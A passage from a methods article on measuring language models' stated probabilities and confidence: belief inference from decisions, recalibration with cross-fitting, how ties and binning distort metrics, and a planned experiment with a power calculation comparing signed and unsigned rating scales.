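Averaging has a guaranteed benefit. The first answer gives the statement a probability of 0.90 and the second implies 0.30. The squared error of their average always equals the average of their squared errors minus the square of half the difference between them:

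| | Error of 0.90 | Error of 0.30 | Average of the two errors | Error of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The statement is false | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

In both cases, averaging improves the Brier score by 0.09 compared with choosing one of the two answers at random, but the average can still score worse than the better answer. If a model overlooks the word "not" and answers +80 both times, the average is 0 and a possibly good judgement is lost. A few very large contradictions, like those in Qwen's stated probabilities, are therefore worth reading individually before averaging.

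Averaging over the negation also doesn't stop the probabilities of rival answers from adding up to more than 1.

### Inferring a belief from decisions

A model's decisions provide another check on its stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number for each case from the model's other answers and tested whether it predicted the answers they had held back. Of the 16 prompts for each case, three asked for a probability or likelihood and 13 asked for a decision. One of the decisions had no stated rule. The other 12 presented four different trade-offs in three ways:

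- **Threshold.** Screen the patient for kidney disease if the probability is at least 20%.
- **Costs.** Missing a patient who has the disease is four times as bad as screening one who doesn't.
- **Bet.** Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise.

All three examples should lead to the same decision, because a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1). If a model screens a patient at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 33%, its decisions suggest that it puts the probability between 10% and 20%.

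Real answers are noisier than this, so the researchers fitted a curve for each decision prompt that gives the chance of a "yes" at each level of belief:

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the belief

The slope *b* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The method assumes that the stated probability varies around the hidden belief, and this sets the scale. After fitting the curves on some cases, the researchers could infer the belief in a new case from a few answers and predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order.

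The finding that one stated probability achieves over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together is also about ranking. The share counts only the improvement over guessing, which would rank half the pairs correctly. If all the other answers together rank 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 86%, the share is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 90%. The share was much lower for weak models, whose decisions were also harder to predict from all their other answers.

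A model can have a high share and still act at the wrong probability, because the fitted curves allow for a wrong threshold. Smolin and Wilder checked the thresholds separately for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three presentations, while those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one.

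The belief also depended partly on the reasoning in a particular run. When the researchers sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case, differences in reasoning explained about half of the variation in the stated probabilities. Decisions were usually easier to predict from a probability stated after the same reasoning than from one stated after different reasoning. Comparing a probability and a decision from separate runs can therefore make a model look more inconsistent than it is.

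### Answering when the penalty is too high

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, report a much less encouraging result. They told ten models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and the reply "ABSTAIN" would score 0. The penalty λ ranged up to 100. The models also stated their confidence.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, a model with confidence *c* should answer only if *c* − (1 − *c*)λ is at least 0, or equivalently if *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The prompt included the penalty but not the threshold.

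The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The table shows results for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the confidence | Actual score | Score if the confidence had decided |
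|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |

Applying the threshold to the stated confidence would have raised every model's score, but all ten would still have scored below zero, the score for abstaining every time. The stated confidence was far too high on these questions, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85, although Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to use informative confidence.

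The share of decisions that match the stated confidence is also a poor measure of judgement. A model that always gives 100% confidence and always answers would score perfectly. GPT-5-nano scored badly partly because it gave lower confidences and then answered anyway.

The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, because it told them to "provide your best answer". A second version told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This version made almost no difference, but it kept the instruction to give a best answer.

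### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. Suppose a model gives four patients probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80, and always screens those above 0.30. Its probabilities predict its decisions perfectly, which is what the main test by Smolin and Wilder measures. But if the instruction was to screen at 10%, the model wrongly fails to screen the second patient, which is the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues count. A model that always answers is an extreme case, with a threshold so low that its confidence never affects whether it answers.

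Studies disagree about whether models adjust to the stakes. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in the screening, game and forecasting tasks, even when the prompt gave only costs or payoffs and the model had to work out the threshold. The ten models in the abstention study did not. Those models were mostly older, and their thresholds were above 90% for the large penalties, compared with 5% to 33% in the GPT-5.6 Terra study. The option to abstain may also matter, because training may give models a strong habit of answering questions. Running the abstention test on GPT-5.6 Terra would help separate these explanations.

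The screening-style tasks are more relevant to choosing a format because they concern a specified event instead of the model's own answer. They could also help in choosing how to convert signed answers to probabilities. If a model that answers +0.6 consistently accepts bets that break even at a probability of 0.75 and rejects those that break even at 0.85, the linear conversion to 0.80 fits its behaviour better than 0.60 or 0.95. This works only for models whose choices respond to the stakes, and a model that is reluctant to bet could appear to hold a lower probability than it does.

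### How stated confidence responds to evidence

A useful probability should also change when the evidence does. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text. These are the results for science questions:

| Text given with the question | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
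|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67% | 0.925 | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 0.943 | 84% | 0.986 | 92% |
| False explanation | 0.827 | 57% | 0.875 | 68% |
| Text about another question | 0.714 | 53% | 0.861 | 70% |

A correct explanation raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant text lowered confidence more than a false explanation did. It should have left confidence unchanged, but it also lowered accuracy, so some loss of confidence was appropriate.

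The results are hard to interpret as changes in belief because the models rated their confidence in whatever answer they gave. If a false explanation leads a model to switch from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts", its confidence can stay high even though its probability for the original answer has dropped sharply. Asking for the probability of the same statement before and after the evidence would avoid this problem. Both models are also old, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

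Such a test could also show whether a model uses a signed scale to report its belief or only the change in that belief. Suppose a prompt states that 10% of patients have a disease and adds only that one particular patient owns a bicycle. When asked on a scale from −1 to +1 whether that patient has the disease, a model reporting its belief should answer about −0.8, and one reporting the change should answer 0.

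## How to compare two ways of asking fairly

To test whether a signed scale works better than percentages, a researcher has to convert both sets of answers to probabilities, and the conversion alone can determine which format scores better. Suppose a model rates two false statements and three true ones on a scale from −1 to +1, then gives a percentage for each in separate conversations.

| Statement | Signed answer | Linear mapping | Curved mapping | Percentage |
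|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 10% |
| False | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 30% |
| True | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| True | +0.6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 75% |
| True | +0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 90% |

The curved mapping is p = 1/(1 + exp(−4s)), where *s* is the signed answer. It leaves 0 at even odds and pushes most other answers towards certainty. The signed answers have a Brier score of 0.0925 under the linear mapping and about 0.071 under the curved one. The percentages score 0.0845 without remapping, so the signed answers do better than the percentages only under the curved mapping.

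That win is unfair because the curve was applied to only one format. If the researcher converts the percentages to the −1 to +1 scale and applies the same curve, the percentages' score falls to 0.059, which is again the better score. The AUROC is 1 in all four cases because every true statement has a higher number than every false one.

### Raw and recalibrated scores

A raw score, which uses a mapping from answers to probabilities fixed in advance, measures how good the numbers are for someone who takes them at face value. A recalibrated score measures how much information the answers contain for someone who has enough statements with known outcomes to fit a mapping. A fair comparison reports both, because one format can have the better raw score and the worse recalibrated score.

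In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 23,391 answers to olympiad maths problems from the open model gpt-oss-120b, along with its stated confidence in each. Its average confidence was 79%, but only 52% of the answers were right.

| Confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| After one-parameter recalibration | 0.242 | 0.722 |
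| After isotonic recalibration | 0.208 | 0.720 |

Writing 52% for every answer would have scored about 0.25, which is better than the stated numbers scored before recalibration. Isotonic recalibration made them clearly better than a constant but did not improve how they ranked the answers.

Isotonic recalibration replaces each number with the share of answers at that number that were right. If a higher number has a lower share than the number below it, the method merges the two groups so that the mapping never decreases. Because the mapping is so flexible, its score can be misleadingly good when the researcher fits and scores it on the same statements. In the five-statement example, an isotonic mapping would convert −0.8 and −0.2 to 0 and everything else to 1, for a perfect Brier score of 0.

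The remedy is cross-fitting. The researcher divides the statements into, for example, five groups, fits the mapping on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) did this with 1,065 items. The original numbers had a calibration error of 0.143. An isotonic mapping reduced it to 0.000 on the items used to fit it but only to 0.108 on held-out items, so most of the apparent improvement was noise.

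Platt scaling is less flexible because it fits only two numbers, a slope *a* and an offset *b*:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The curve in the first example has *a* = 4 and *b* = 0. On the 1,065 items, Platt scaling had a held-out error of 0.078. It also suits signed scales, because the offset shows what probability an answer of 0 corresponds to. With an offset of −2.2, an answer of 0 becomes a probability of about 0.10, which would suggest that the model uses 0 for something other than even odds. To treat both formats equally, the researcher should first put the answers from both on the same −1 to +1 range, then fit the same kind of mapping to each, using the same groups of statements.

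Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers as long as its slope is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive slope in all 22 model-task combinations it examined. Isotonic mappings can create ties, and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that this can disturb rankings when the mapping is fitted on few statements.

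Recalibration can also produce numbers that are accurate on average but nearly constant. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that calibration error often fell from above 0.4 to below 0.03, while the confidences lost almost all their ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper attributes this loss to the recalibration. But a strictly increasing mapping can't change how the confidences are ranked, so it is more likely that the original numbers contained little information and the best mapping moved them close to the average.

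Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, offer a way to see where a format loses points. They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from giving every statement the same probability, equal to the overall share of true statements. Discrimination is how much isotonic recalibration improves on that score, and miscalibration is how much it improves on the score of the original probabilities. In the five-statement example, switching from the linear mapping to the curved one lowers miscalibration from 0.0925 to 0.071, while uncertainty and discrimination both stay at 0.24.

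This split relies on an isotonic mapping fitted to the same outcomes it describes. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) therefore uses the split only as a description and keeps the held-out Brier score as the main result. The same approach is sensible here.

### What crowded answers do to the metrics

A new scale can change which few numbers a model's answers cluster on, and this affects some metrics even when the model's judgement stays the same.

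Expected calibration error (ECE) is especially sensitive to how answers are binned. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to 50 statements, all of them true, and 100% to another 50, of which 45 are true. If both groups fall in a bin that runs from 90% to 100%, the average probability and the share of true statements are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. If the software puts answers of exactly 90% in the bin below, each group is 10 points off, and the ECE for the same answers is 0.10.

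Dai and Wang note that when answers crowd together, most bins are empty or nearly empty, so small changes to the bins can move many answers at once. Results also depend heavily on the bins when there are few data points. With 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different calibration plots from 9, 10 and 11 bins. When a format produces only a dozen different answers, each answer can be its own bin. The Brier score avoids the problem because it needs no bins.

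Crowding lowers AUROC by creating ties, each of which counts as half a correct pair. If a model puts the true statement higher in 80% of the pairs it doesn't tie, its AUROC is 0.80 without ties and 0.71 if 30% of all pairs are tied. Ties are common in practice. When Jiang's group compared right and wrong answers from the same round of a discussion, 32.7% of the pairs had equal confidence. The loss matters to anyone who needs a ranking, but the researcher should report the share of ties so that readers can tell how much of it comes from a coarse format and how much from wrongly ordered pairs.

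The effect is largest on the accuracy-rejection curve. To draw it, a researcher sorts the answers by confidence, sets aside the least confident ones, and plots the accuracy of the rest against the share set aside. If confidence is informative, accuracy rises as more answers are set aside. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, where higher is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 when all the answers have been set aside.

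When answers crowd onto a few confidence values, the curve has only a few points, and the researcher has to choose how to interpolate between them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its old level until the next point. If a model is right 70% of the time and always states 95% confidence, its curve has one real point, an accuracy of 0.70 with nothing set aside, plus the conventional accuracy of 1 at the end. The area under the curve is 0.85 with linear interpolation and 0.70 with stepwise, so linear interpolation adds 0.15 even though the stated confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

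Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice can reverse a ranking. These are their results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tasks:

| Source of the confidence | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| One stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Two guesses, each with a stated number | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 |
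| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among four answers went from the best of the five methods to the worst. It has very few possible values, so its curve is mostly long straight lines. Token probabilities hardly ever tie, and the area under their curve didn't change. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement fell from first to last of the four methods tested.

They recommend stepwise interpolation, which is much safer than straight lines but slightly harsh, because a user who wants to set aside only part of a tied group can choose at random. On the film reviews in their study, accuracy on the remaining reviews was 97.9% after setting aside 205 of 872, and 98.7% at the next possible cut, 345. Setting aside a random half of the 140 tied reviews between those cuts would give about 98.2% on average, which is close to the straight line. The straight line is most misleading at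 the end of the curve, where it rises to an accuracy of 100% that no answers support. Averaging over random choices within ties treats formats with many ties the same way as fine-grained ones.

### Keeping everything else equal

Both formats should get the same statements, and each statement should appear with its exact negation. This makes exactly half the items true, which matters because a format that pushes answers upward can otherwise look better than it is. If a format adds a constant *c* to every probability, the Brier score changes by

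c² + 2c × (average probability − share of true statements)

Suppose 70% of the statements are true and the model's average probability is 0.55. Adding 0.09 to every probability, the size of the shift in the Allensbach survey, improves the score by about 0.019, although the model separates true statements from false ones no better than before. If half the statements are true and the average is 0.50, the same shift worsens the score by 0.008.

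Negations also help show whether a model's probabilities reflect only how familiar a topic is. Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence method that used the difficulty of each question but not the answer being judged. Its AUROC was still 0.83. On pairs of a statement and its negation, a score that depends only on the topic has an AUROC of 0.50. Half of the affirmative sentences should be false, because otherwise the word "not" would help predict whether a sentence is true.

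Fixed statements are better than the model's own answers for comparing two ways of asking. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled confidences from three open models, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. If models rated their own answers the same way on a signed scale, they would almost never use the negative half, so the experiment would hardly test it.

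The endpoint labels need their own control. If the signed prompt uses "certainly false" and the unsigned one uses "no confidence", any difference in the answers could come from the words rather than the numbers. Testing every scale with every set of labels separates the two effects and shows whether the effect of the labels depends on the scale.

Each format needs several prompts, because a format may win only with one particular wording. Messing (2026) stresses in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from wording. In his safety and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. The effect of wording varies in size, though, and on MMLU accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The wordings in a comparison should all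 ask for the same quantity, so "probability" and "confidence" don't count as paraphrases.

Each format should also get the same number of tuning attempts, on statements that don't appear in the final test. If the Brier scores of different wordings vary with a standard deviation of 0.005, a researcher who tries ten wordings of the signed prompt and keeps the best one can expect it to score about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. That is an advantage of nearly 0.008 over an unsigned prompt that got one try.

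Invalid answers and refusals should stay in the count. Suppose a format scores 0.15 on the 90% of statements where it gives a usable number and would have scored 0.25 on the rest. Dropping the failures makes its score 0.15 instead of 0.16. Failures cluster on hard items. In the maths discussions that Jiang's group studied, 14.9% of the selected answers were invalid, but the share was 0.7% when at least one model in that round had found a correct answer.

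When the model sometimes fails to give a number, a researcher can first score only the statements for which it gave one in both formats, then score all statements with each failure set to 0.5. The 0.5 is a penalty for the missing number, not a claim about what the model believes. If the two analyses favour different formats, the result depends on the failures, and readers need to know that.

Both ways of asking should also use the same settings, such as temperature and reasoning. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make results look steadier. In his example of a true-or-false test, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 removes the randomness of each answer but triples the smallest variance the scores can have, because the model then always answers "true" when its probability of "true" is above one half.

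The uncertainty interval has to treat each topic as one unit, because a statement, its negation and all their rewordings are not independent evidence. Miller found that allowing for related questions raised the standard error on one reading test from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The usual solution is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The computer draws topics at random with replacement, keeps all answers about a topic together, and recalculates the difference between the formats. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate intervals for paired and clustered data.

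The paper on disposition drift also includes two checks worth copying. A null test compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions, so the true difference is zero. A positive control introduces a change with a known effect, to confirm that the method can detect that effect. When comparing scales, the positive control could be a note that the user's gut feeling is "around 70%", which made probabilities less consistent in the study of Dutch books.

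### An experiment on the minus sign

Comparing −100 to +100 with 0 to 100 changes two things at once. The signed scale has negative numbers, and it also has 201 possible answers instead of 101. A scale from 0 to 200 has 201 answers and no minus sign, so adding it helps to separate the two. Crossing the three scales with two sets of labels gives six cells:

| Scale | Clear labels | Vague labels |
|---|---|---|
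| −100 to +100 | "certainly false" to "certainly true" | "not confident" to "completely confident" |
| 0 to 100 | the same | the same |
| 0 to 200 | the same | the same |

Every cell uses the same four versions of a neutral instruction, such as "Rate this statement on the following scale". None of them contains "probability" or "confidence", because either word would fit one set of labels better than the other. The middle of the scale has no label, since defining it might remove the effect under study. The model may reply "no answer" in every cell, and each statement and each negation is rated in its own conversation.

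The topics should range in difficulty for the model. If it knows nearly all the answers, every format will score close to zero. A few extra statements with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn, can show which mapping the model seems to use.

The main outcome is the difference in raw Brier score between −100 to +100 and 0 to 100 with clear labels, using the linear mapping. Choosing one main comparison in advance prevents the researcher from searching through many differences for one that looks significant. The other outcomes help to explain it:

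- the cross-fitted Brier score and AUROC;
- the upward shift, measured as half the amount by which the probabilities of a statement and its negation exceed 1 in total;
- the outward shift, measured as the change in the average distance from 0.5;
- the share of answers at the exact middle of the scale, and the number of different answers.

The pattern across the three scales suggests a cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
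|---|---|
| The signed scale differs from both unsigned scales | The minus sign, or the zero in the middle |
| The two 201-step scales agree and differ from 0 to 100 | The number of steps |
| Only the 0 to 200 scale differs | An unfamiliar range |
| The signed scale differs only with vague labels | A change in the meaning of the bottom label |

The 0 to 200 scale is an imperfect control, because few people use it and 100 means even odds instead of certainty. If a model mistakenly answers with a percentage, such as 95 for near certainty, the conversion gives a probability of only 0.475. This error is easy to spot, because well-known truths would end up near even odds. If the budget allows a fourth scale, −50 to +50 is a good choice. It has 101 possible answers, like 0 to 100, so the researcher could measure the effect of the minus sign with both 101 and 201 possible answers.

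### How many topics the experiment needs

A Brier difference of 0.01 is a reasonable target, because shifting all of a calibrated model's probabilities by a constant 0.10 raises its Brier score by that much. Smaller effects are quite possible. When Merdjanovska's group replaced a 0 to 100 scale with 0 to 9, the stepwise area under the accuracy-rejection curve changed by 0.003 for Qwen3-32B and 0.002 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

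The number of topics depends on how much the results vary, and the variation has several sources. For each topic, wording and scale, take the average Brier score of the statement and its negation. Subtracting one scale's score from another's cancels whatever makes a topic hard or a wording poor on both scales. The variance of the average difference *D* is then

Var(D) = A/N + B/V + C/(N × V)

where *N* is the number of topics and *V* the number of wordings. *A* describes how much the gap between the scales varies from topic to topic, *B* how much it varies from wording to wording, and *C* everything else, including the randomness of single answers. This is a simplified version of the formula that Messing uses to plan evaluations. Statisticians call *A*, *B* and *C* variance components and estimate them by fitting a mixed model, a regression that treats the topics and wordings as random samples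 from larger groups.

An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level requires a standard error of at most 0.01/2.80, or 0.0036, which corresponds to a variance of 0.0000127. The 2.80 comes from Miller's sample-size formula and is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

No published data give the components for signed scales, so these values are assumptions: *A* is 0.0100, meaning that the gap varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.10, and *C* is 0.0128. With four wordings and no variation between them, the calculation is

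N = (0.0100 + 0.0128/4)/0.0000127, or about 1,040.

Variation between wordings can raise this number a lot:

| Standard deviation of the gap across wordings | Wordings | Topics needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | about 1,040 |
| 0.004 | 4 | about 1,510 |
| 0.008 | 4 | no number is enough |
| 0.008 | 8 | about 2,450 |

In the third row, *B*/*V* is 0.000016, which is above the limit even without the topics' contribution, so the only way to get below it is to use more wordings.

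The wording term matters only if the researcher wants to generalize to other wordings. Someone who will always use these four prompts can leave it out. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents. The two have different uncertainty intervals.

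The negations balance the set and test for symmetry, but they don't double the sample. If a model gives a statement 0.8 and its negation 0.2, both answers have the same squared error, so the second doesn't make the Brier score more precise.

Comparing scales on the same topics, known as a paired comparison, takes far fewer topics than using different ones for each scale. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can. In this example, one wording and shared topics would require about 1,790 topics. Different topics for each scale would require about 9,040 per scale, if squared errors vary as they do for a calibrated model that always answers 80%.

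A plan with 1,600 topics, two statements per topic, four wordings and six cells takes 76,800 calls for each model. The researcher should also repeat some prompts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a design with one run per prompt can't separate random noise from real interactions, and uses three runs. Running 200 of the topics two more times adds 19,200 calls, bringing the total to 96,000. Repeating every prompt would waste calls. In Messing's test on MMLU, a design that used two thirds of its calls for repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that used those calls for new questions and wordings.

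Estimates from a pilot with perhaps 100 topics should replace the assumed values before the main run. The estimate of *B* will be rough, because four wordings are too few to show reliably how wordings vary in general, so planning for a value larger than the estimate is prudent.

The researcher should also decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter. If the 90% interval for the difference lies between −0.01 and +0.01, the two scales are equivalent for most purposes. If the interval runs from −0.02 to +0.03, the difference is not significant, but it could still be large enough to matter.

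### What to report

A reader can check a comparison of two formats if it includes:

- the full prompt for every cell, the model version, the temperature and the reasoning setting;
- the number of wordings tried for each format, including the rejected ones;
- the mapping, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the outcomes;
- raw and cross-fitted Brier scores for each format;
- AUROC with the share of tied pairs, and the most common answers with their frequencies;
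- the bin edges for any ECE and the interpolation for any accuracy-rejection curve;
- the number of invalid answers and refusals in each cell, and how the scores treat them;
- the number of topics, and an interval for the difference that resamples whole topics.
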